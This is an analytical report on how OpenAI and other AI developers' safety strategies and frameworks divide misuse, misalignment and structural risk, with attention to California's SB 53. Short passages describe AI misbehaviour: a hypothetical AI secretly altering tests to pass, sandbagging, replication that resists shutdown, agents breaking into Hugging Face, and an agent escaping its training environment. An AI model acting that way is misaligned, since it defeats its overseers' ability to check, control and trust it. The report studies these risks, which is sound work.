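# How AI developers' safety strategy documents divide misalignment, misuse and structural risk

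## What these documents are and how they divide AI risk

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety strategy documents to explain which dangers they see in the technology and how they plan to deal with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published at least one. The companies usually sort the dangers by cause. A person may use an AI system to do harm (misuse), a system may act against its developers' intentions (misalignment), or harm may result from competition and other circumstances that no single company controls (structural risk). Detailed plans mostly concern misuse and misalignment. The documents differ considerably in how they treat the remaining risks and in how easily a reader can tell that something has been left out.

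### Essays, research agendas and safety frameworks

A strategy essay gives a company's view of where AI is heading and of its own part in that. An early example is OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), which describes how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. OpenAI has published further essays since. Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) describes the company's research and explains why a company worried about AI builds it. Such essays state beliefs and intentions but rarely include a test that a model must pass or a deadline, so an outsider has little to hold the company to.

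In a research agenda, scientists set out which technical problems they think matter and which methods they plan to try. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is the main example in this report. The scientists commit their own effort to the research, but they do not normally say what the company will do with a model if the research fails.

Safety frameworks are company policies that tie named levels of model capability to required safeguards. A company typically begins with a path to severe harm, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help. It then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make this possible, and makes that ability a capability threshold. The company tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must add protections, for instance against theft of the model or dangerous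 requests from users, before going further. In Microsoft's framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions under which the company would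 stop developing a model.

Five of these frameworks matter here:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest, and the company describes it as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and OpenAI undertakes in it not to release very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards.
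- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework covers malicious use and loss of control.

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach.

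### How binding they are

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a California law, SB 53, has required them of some developers since 1 January 2026 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since passed their own safety framework laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) characterises California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check it.

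SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. In the same incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small events.

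Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by writing a second document. Anthropic introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The better-known policies are therefore still voluntary, and the legal duties attach to the less familiar documents.

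The difference has already caused a dispute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a system of risk tiers for its models, with loss of control among the categories. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing several models without publishing any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had instead published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in a compliance document, but generally not for breaking the same promise in an essay.

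SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in essays, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, among other things, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

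### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

In the late 2010s, writers on AI risk mostly divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, especially with malicious intent, such as a fraudster faking a voice. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted that both categories were useful but argued that they missed a great deal.

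Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both headings focus on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the system or the system that failed. Remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology or punishment of the culprit. The causes often go much further back. Even when a technology works as designed and nobody abuses it, it can make harm more likely by changing the "structure" of a situation, their term for people's surroundings and incentives.

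They draw this distinction by asking whether the harm would be much less likely if one agent had behaved differently, for example if a malicious person had lost access to the system or an engineer had taken more care. If so, the older categories are adequate. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

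Zwetsloot and Dafoe give nuclear deterrence as one example of structural risk. A state deters attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. AI that analyzes surveillance data might let a rival find the submarines and missile launchers that were supposed to survive. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are defensive. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even though the war itself might not involve AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was.

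Circumstances also influence AI systems, and an accident can have a structural cause. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. At the time, the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

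On this account, structure is a way of looking at any harm, including harm that also counts as misuse or accident. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), published five months later, instead makes structural risks a third category, covering whatever does not quite fit narrow definitions of safety failures and misuse. The change matters for strategy documents because a company can drop a category without changing the rest of its plan. A perspective that applies to every harm is harder to drop, since the pressure that led engineers to disable Uber's brake could equally weaken a safeguard against misuse.

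Some documents now split the accident category as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Google DeepMind's paper uses the same distinction but calls accidents "mistakes".

A hypothetical case illustrates the four terms. Suppose banks let AI systems write their software. A thief who gets such a system to write code for draining accounts is misusing it. If the system learns in training that passing tests earns approval, and it secretly alters the tests even though its developers plainly do not want that, it is misaligned. If it misreads an ambiguous instruction and rounds every payment the wrong way, it has made a mistake. Finally, suppose every bank lays off its human reviewers because its rivals have, and they all come to depend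 on the same two or three systems. One shared flaw could then stop payments across a country. This risk is structural because no single bank could have prevented it by being cautious.

Some documents divide AI risk differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has separate headings for competition, which it calls "AI race", and for failures inside organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three groups and describes them as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The headings correspond roughly as follows.

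| Work | A person intends harm | The AI system acts against its developers' intent | Something fails and nobody meant harm | Harm comes from wider circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse | accident | accident | structural perspective |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | malicious use | rogue AIs | organisational risks | AI race |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | misuse | misalignment | mistakes | structural risks |
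| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | misuse | malfunctions | malfunctions | systemic risks |

"Systemic" has different meanings in different documents. In the international report, it refers to the effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy, which is close to structural risk. In its compliance document, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" as a legal term for the severe dangers that Californian and European law cover, and lists four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

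### Five ways to leave a problem out

No plan covers everything. An omission can be sensible, and it can come about in several ways. For example, a county's plan for a new road might contain no measures against traffic noise.

The planners may say that noise is outside the plan's scope, which is a *declared exclusion*. They may promise to study noise themselves after settling the route, which is a *deferral*. In a *handover*, they say that noise is a matter for the town council, which can set speed limits. *Exclusion by definition* is less visible: the planners say they will address every hazard that could kill or injure a road user, and since noise does neither, they exclude it without mentioning it. With *silence*, the plan has chapters on bridges, drainage and junctions, but the planners never mention noise or give a rule for what the plan should cover.

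Someone who sleeps beside the road has reason to care how the plan leaves out noise. After a declared exclusion, she knows to look elsewhere. A deferral gives her something to check in a year. A handover to the council helps her only if the council knows about the job, accepts it and has the power to do it. Exclusion by definition is easy to miss, because a promise to deal with every hazard sounds complete until she checks her own problem against the wording. If the plan doesn't mention noise, she can't tell whether the planners forgot it or thought it trivial. Planners can also combine these approaches, for example by declaring noise out of scope and naming the council in the same sentence.

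Three questions apply to every document below: how its authors divide risk, what they leave out and in which of these ways, and who they expect to deal with the rest.

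## OpenAI's strategy essays from "Planning for AGI and beyond" onwards

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023, about three months after it released ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI warns that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Four years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued that misuse and accidents were too narrow a pair of categories, and societal disruption covers much of what they thought was missing. OpenAI declares nothing out of scope and promises to act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they could destroy humanity or its prospects. But its plans for the three dangers are very uneven.

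### A technical plan and a conversation

OpenAI's most specific plan is for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People judge a model's answers during training, and they become worse judges as the answers get harder to check. Someone who has not read a long report, for example, cannot easily tell whether a model has summarised it correctly. OpenAI therefore wants AI systems to help people evaluate such answers and monitor complicated systems, and later to help invent better alignment techniques. It also wants tests that show when current techniques are failing, and it says that safety must advance faster relative to capabilities. The essay contains no deadlines or targets, but a researcher could start work from the plan.

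"Planning for AGI and beyond" has no separate plan for misuse. OpenAI expects to give its products "quite constrained" default settings and to let users change them, within "extremely wide bounds" that society should eventually agree on. The essay mentions malicious users again only as one reason the company might later release models less freely.

OpenAI relies mainly on gradual releases to limit societal disruption. If people meet a series of somewhat better systems instead of one enormous jump, they have time to see what the technology does, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI can carry out this measure itself, but it works only if society adapts about as fast as the releases come, and a release can also push competitors to hurry. OpenAI lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the effects that could make it "significantly change" its deployment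 plans, but does not say how anyone would know when to change them.

OpenAI leaves the remaining questions to everyone, hoping for "a global conversation about three key questions": how to govern AI systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly and how to share access to them. It does not say who should convene the conversation or what would count as an answer, so no one is clearly responsible for settling these questions. The closest candidate is "the institutions of the world", which OpenAI thinks will need more capabilities and experience before they can make complex decisions about AGI.

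Even so, OpenAI did not think solving alignment would be enough. Near its end, the essay says that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could do the world grievous harm, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". Better alignment would not protect anyone from such a regime. It might make matters worse, since a government that wants to dominate others has more use for a system that reliably obeys it. The essay does not discuss how the two dangers conflict. Fear of misalignment gives a developer reason to slow down, but fear of losing to an autocracy gives it reason to hurry, unless the autocracy slows down too.

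OpenAI says it will likely be important for AGI developers to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". It adds in brackets that slowing down may be important "to give society enough time to adapt", even if technical alignment does not require it. On this view, a company could have a good reason to wait even if its model did exactly what its developers intended.

### Three definitions and five principles

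OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defines the three dangers. Human misuse covers cases where people "apply AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values". The examples include scams, phishing and helping malicious people do harm on a new scale, but also the suppression of free speech and thought through censorship, surveillance, political bias or personalised propaganda. This is much broader than the usual picture of misuse by terrorists or fraudsters. Governments would be among the main culprits, and their actions might be legal in their own countries. Read strictly, the definition requires a violation of both laws and democratic values, which would exclude legal censorship, but the examples suggest that OpenAI means to include it.

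The definition of misaligned AI is just as broad. It covers any behavior "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent", such as acting for a user with unintended bad consequences or undermining human control. The system need not know it is doing anything wrong, so the definition also covers what Google DeepMind calls mistakes. The bank software that misread an instruction and rounded every payment the wrong way would count as misaligned. OpenAI does not explain whose values are "relevant". If a model helps a user deceive somebody, it follows the user's intent but violates the victim's values, so the same event could count as both misuse and misalignment.

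In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the boundary between misuse and autonomous misaligned actions "will blur as AI gains more agency". He has in mind an agent that someone has trained and instructed to do harm, and that then goes further than its operator wanted. Cutting off the operator's access might come too late to stop it.

Societal disruption covers the harmful effects of rapid change, such as "increasing social tensions and inequality" or shifts in a society's dominant values. It also includes the risk that authoritarian states will pull ahead of democracies by using AGI more effectively. The autocratic regime in the 2023 essay therefore now falls under both misuse, for surveilling its own citizens, and societal disruption, for its lead over other countries.

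OpenAI expects some disruption to be manageable, some inseparable from progress and some unavoidable. "Societies will have to find ways of democratically deciding about these trade-offs", it writes, and many solutions will require "complex coordination and shared responsibility". OpenAI again hands these decisions to society. It presumably has a part in the shared responsibility, but it does not say what that part is.

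Most of the page is about five principles, and these deal mainly with alignment:

- *Embracing uncertainty* means testing models before and after release. The examples of what to look for are malicious use and a model that deceives its operator. OpenAI also repeats its argument that gradual releases give society time to adapt.
- *Defense in depth* means combining safety training, monitoring and information security, so that an attack or an alignment failure would have to get past all of them.
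- *Methods that scale* are alignment techniques that improve as models become more capable, such as having one model write critiques that help people notice flaws in another's work.
- *Human control* is about building written policies and human values into models, and about making sure that people can still intervene when agents run outside a company's own data centers.
- *Community effort* includes publishing safety research, funding outside work, supporting government expertise and proposing "common sense rules of the road".

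None of the five principles mentions inequality, social tension or authoritarian states getting ahead. The principles also cover less of misuse than the definition does. Monitoring customers may catch a scammer, but it does little to stop a government from censoring its citizens with its own model.

OpenAI says it mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today", which may explain the imbalance. This rule is sensible for a company with limited staff, but it will tend to rank structural risks low even when the possible harm is very large. It can therefore have nearly the same effect as declaring those risks out of scope.

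The 2025 page also omits the call for a coordinated slowdown. Instead, OpenAI writes that in its current view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company would work to reduce them, and in the meantime might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. OpenAI leaves the hardest tradeoffs to its Preparedness Framework.

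### The call to slow down since 2023

OpenAI had made the call more specific in May 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capabilities to a certain rate per year. They also expected the world to need an international authority like the IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear facilities. This authority would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how a system was deployed.

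OpenAI's essays rarely state what they exclude, but this post has a section headed "What's not in scope". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not want licences or audits for models well below the threshold, whose risks they thought comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide issues such as what an AI system may say. These exclusions limit what a regulator would do, not OpenAI's own safety work.

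In 2023, OpenAI thought that slowing down would probably be important, partly for society's sake. By November 2025, it presented slowing down only as an option to consider, and the only reason it gave was to study the systems. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that safety research can inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems". This decision would arise as AI approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

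In the same post, OpenAI still expects disruption. It says that the economic transition may be "very difficult in some ways" and that even "the fundamental socioeconomic contract" may have to change. To deal with AI's risks to society, it proposes an "AI resilience ecosystem", similar to the software, standards and emergency teams that developed around cybersecurity. National governments would encourage this through industrial policy. OpenAI also asks the leading developers to share "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", but does not describe any. It wants minimal additional regulation for models about as capable as those that existed at the time.

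OpenAI gave its 2023 reason again the following spring. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further with our work". In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". They thought this was needed especially because commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Yet one of the three main goals in the same post is to build an automated AI researcher, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. Even if that is right,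 OpenAI was working to speed up the same development that it wanted an international organization to be able to slow.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two months later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One of his reasons was that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to find out what it was doing. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that over the same weekend OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer,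 Lehane (2026), asked for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should "slow or stop".

The most detailed version so far is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman also write that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". At the first threshold, the check would focus on whether developers can still keep track of what a model is doing.

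Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the number. Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's own scores a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that Pachocki acknowledges the scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is presumably why the proposal includes other tests.

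The argument for shared rules is structural. A lab that is careful on its own falls behind labs that are not, so careful labs need assurance that their rivals will stop too. As evidence, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

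The proposal also resembles the bracketed remark of 2023 in giving a reason for restraint that would apply even if alignment succeeded. Faisal quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that, even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In 2023, though, the reason was that society might need time. A check on whether developers can monitor a model does not measure whether society needs more time. A model could pass the check easily and still put people out of work faster than they could find new jobs. In another handover, Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

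Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Faisal adds that they do not mention government involvement, even though Lehane had asked for mandatory rules in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, the technology writer Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems fair for limits that loosen as developers grow more confident. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could be a real constraint, but only if someone other than the developer judges the demonstration, and the post, unlike the May 2023 proposal, does not provide for an inspector.

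### What is left of the 2023 commitments

The 2023 essay also described limits on OpenAI itself. The company capped the returns its shareholders could earn, so that it would not have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, even by cancelling its obligations to shareholders. These were the essay's most concrete measures against structural risk, because they were meant to change the incentives behind OpenAI's decisions.

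OpenAI introduced its profit cap to protect its decisions from financial pressure, but gave it up when it needed investors' money. In October 2025, it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider the public good as well as profit. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the restructuring ended the capped-profit model and secured a $30 billion investment from SoftBank, which could have cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept its old structure. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion.

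OpenAI says that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. According to the copy of the 2023 essay in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI added a note on 28 October 2025 to say that the information about its structure is outdated and to link to a newer page. The note does not mention the cap, so readers have to compare the essay with the newer page to find out what has changed.

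Several of the other commitments were really opinions about what developers in general should do, and OpenAI still holds most of them.

| In the 2023 essay | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A cap on shareholders' returns | Gone since October 2025 |
| A nonprofit that governs the company | Still in place |
| Independent audits before developers release new systems | OpenAI supports laws on independent assessment |
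| Public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model | OpenAI says its own framework requires it to slow or stop in some cases, and asks for shared standards |
| An agreement to limit the growth of computing power, if it becomes important | OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds |
| Coordination to slow down at critical junctures | OpenAI reports a pause of its own and asks other labs to agree on limits |

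In 2023, OpenAI promised to say more about audits "later this year". In September 2026, Lehane wrote that the leading labs still "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He endorsed a California bill to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI also cited a clause in its Charter, its founding statement of principles, about helping other organizations advance safety in the late stages of AGI development instead of racing them. Altman and Brockman's complaint that careful labs fall behind suggests the race is well under way.

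OpenAI's account of who might hold too much power has become broader. In 2023, its example was an autocratic regime. In 2026, Altman also warns against a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, and says that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. OpenAI writes in "Introducing AI Futures" that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. Its main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI, a product it sells. Wide access can make misuse easier, and OpenAI accepts that the balance of power would also be wrong if any malicious person could easily harm millions. Altman says that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but does not say who would decide when.

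## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its test for which risks to track

In its essays, OpenAI leaves the hardest decisions about releasing a model to its Preparedness Framework, which describes what the company will do when a model becomes dangerous in one of a few named ways. The first version, which OpenAI (2023) called a beta, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without help. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion, rearranged the rest and published specific criteria for deciding which risks to track. These criteria largely determine which of the dangers in the essays can delay a release.

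### How version 2 works

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

When OpenAI decides that a capability could lead to severe harm, it can put that capability in one of two groups. For *Tracked Categories*, OpenAI tests its models before each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. *Research Categories* are capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to study these and develop tests for them. The Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), autonomous replication,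 undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly easier, and a model at the Critical threshold introduces a way of causing it that has no real precedent.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work without people |
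| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 |

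OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI is trying to build would probably cross the Critical threshold for self-improvement.

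OpenAI plans separately for malicious users exploiting a model's capabilities to cause harm and for a misaligned model causing harm by itself. It might address misuse by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests even when people try to trick it, or that only trustworthy people have access. It might address misalignment by showing that the model cannot carry out a harmful task alone, or that it applies human values consistently in unfamiliar situations.

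The framework covers misuse and misalignment but not the other two parts of the usual division, mistakes and the dangers of many agents interacting. Zvi Mowshowitz's critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), points out that Google considers those too. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearly better than the old one, partly because it takes misaligned models inside the company seriously, but "totally inadequate" on misalignment. A copy of the same post notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. However, OpenAI says it may require a report on such safeguards for any High or Critical model that can carry out long tasks without direction.

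A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can do so without the committee. The board may reverse that decision. Mowshowitz doubts that it would, and concludes that Sam Altman decides every release.

### The five criteria

To become a Tracked Category, a capability has to create a risk that meets all five of these conditions:

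- *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can find or build tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* At least one plausible scenario reaches the level of damage in the definition.
- *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI, at least not on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of culprit.
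- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Once the outcome has occurred, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The criteria draw partly on those in Meta's framework. Most of them are about whether a danger is real and large. The "net new" criterion makes the test stricter than it may seem, because it compares every model with the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on the market, every release might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total danger grew.

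A risk can fail the "measurable" or "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion however large it is. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from the tracked list to the Research Categories in 2025. It said this was because it cannot fully study their development without classified information, not because they would do too little damage.

### Four risks put through the test

The table below applies the criteria to four risks. OpenAI has published its decisions about the first three but has not said how each risk scored on each criterion. The entries above the bottom row are therefore an interpretation of the framework, not OpenAI's assessment.

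| | A novice makes a bioweapon | Autonomous replication | Mass persuasion | Slow job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Not yet clear | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Only through its consequences | Yes |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the cost | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably | Disputed | No |
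| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Research Category | Outside the framework | Not mentioned |

The criteria work best for cases like bioweapons. A model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen, which that person could not have done in 2021. Experts can test how useful the model's advice is. An outbreak could kill thousands of people, and no later measure could reverse those deaths.

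*Autonomous replication* means a model survives on its own, copies itself, resists shutdown and obtains the resources to keep going. OpenAI's definition also requires crimes that add up to severe harm, so the risk is necessarily severe. It would also be new, and it could well be irremediable because the model resists shutdown. OpenAI says only that the threat models, its accounts of how the harm would come about, are "not yet sufficiently mature". This suggests the risk falls short on plausibility or measurability, which better research could change. If the risk develops, OpenAI plans to make it a Tracked Category.

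*Mass persuasion* is harder to classify. Suppose a government uses a model to hold a personal, well-informed conversation with every voter in a neighboring country and swings an election. Researchers can measure how much a model changes people's minds in an experiment, but they can't easily measure the effect on a country. Propaganda is old, but conversations with millions of people at almost no cost would be new. The main difficulty is that severity is measured in deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election counts only if it leads to something like a war or an economic collapse.

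*Slow job loss* can easily meet the minimum for severe harm. Suppose that AI displaces a million workers a year for ten years, and that each of them earns $20,000 less a year for the next five years. The lost wages come to $1 trillion, several times the minimum, although gains elsewhere in the economy might offset some of it. The cause is plausible, and developers already test models on office work. But the risk fails the last criterion, because the harm builds up gradually and governments can respond with retraining, benefits or taxes. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage in an afternoon would meet that criterion, even though it would cost less than a third as much.

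OpenAI's wording tends to exclude slow harm, though OpenAI does not say so. Harm that builds up over years is not instantaneous, so it can qualify only if it is irremediable, and somebody could nearly always still do something about a gradual problem. OpenAI does not say for whom a remedy has to be feasible, so a law that a parliament could pass but probably won't might be enough to exclude a risk. Some slow harms also become harder to reverse as they grow, and by the time they clearly count as irremediable, it is too late to prepare for them. For example, if companies stop training people for work that AI now does, they may find after twenty years that nobody is left to teach it.

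A reasonable case for the criterion is that preparing in advance matters most when there will be no second chance. Even Mowshowitz, who dislikes the rule, accepts that harms people can deal with after they start are good candidates for leaving out. Holding back a model is also a poor way to prevent unemployment. If OpenAI withheld one that could do bookkeeping, accounting firms would probably buy one from a competitor. But that argument is about what OpenAI can control, which none of the five criteria mentions, so as written they would exclude job loss even if OpenAI were the only AI company.

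Sudden structural harm poses a different problem. If banks shared a model and a flaw in it stopped payments across a country, the damage would be immediate and might be severe. But OpenAI could not measure this risk by testing the model, because the risk depends on how many banks use it and whether they have kept an alternative. The framework starts with what one model can do, but a structural risk may depend mostly on other factors.

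OpenAI can be flexible when it wants to track a risk. Faster AI research does not hurt anyone directly, but OpenAI tracks self-improvement because rapid acceleration might have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" and outpace the company's ability to oversee its models. It calls this risk plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable". One could describe the political effects of a very persuasive model in much the same way.

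### How persuasion left the framework

In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as making a highly polished podcast or talking with one person at a time, and that a model could do it with almost none. A low-risk model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium-risk model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A high-risk model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

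Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or below in every risk category after safeguards. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when the company removed that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them.

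The timing does not show that OpenAI was trying to avoid a limit. Version 2 allows the release of models with High capability if they have adequate safeguards, so a persuasion category would not necessarily have blocked any release. It would have required OpenAI to decide which safeguards against persuasion are adequate and to publish information about them.

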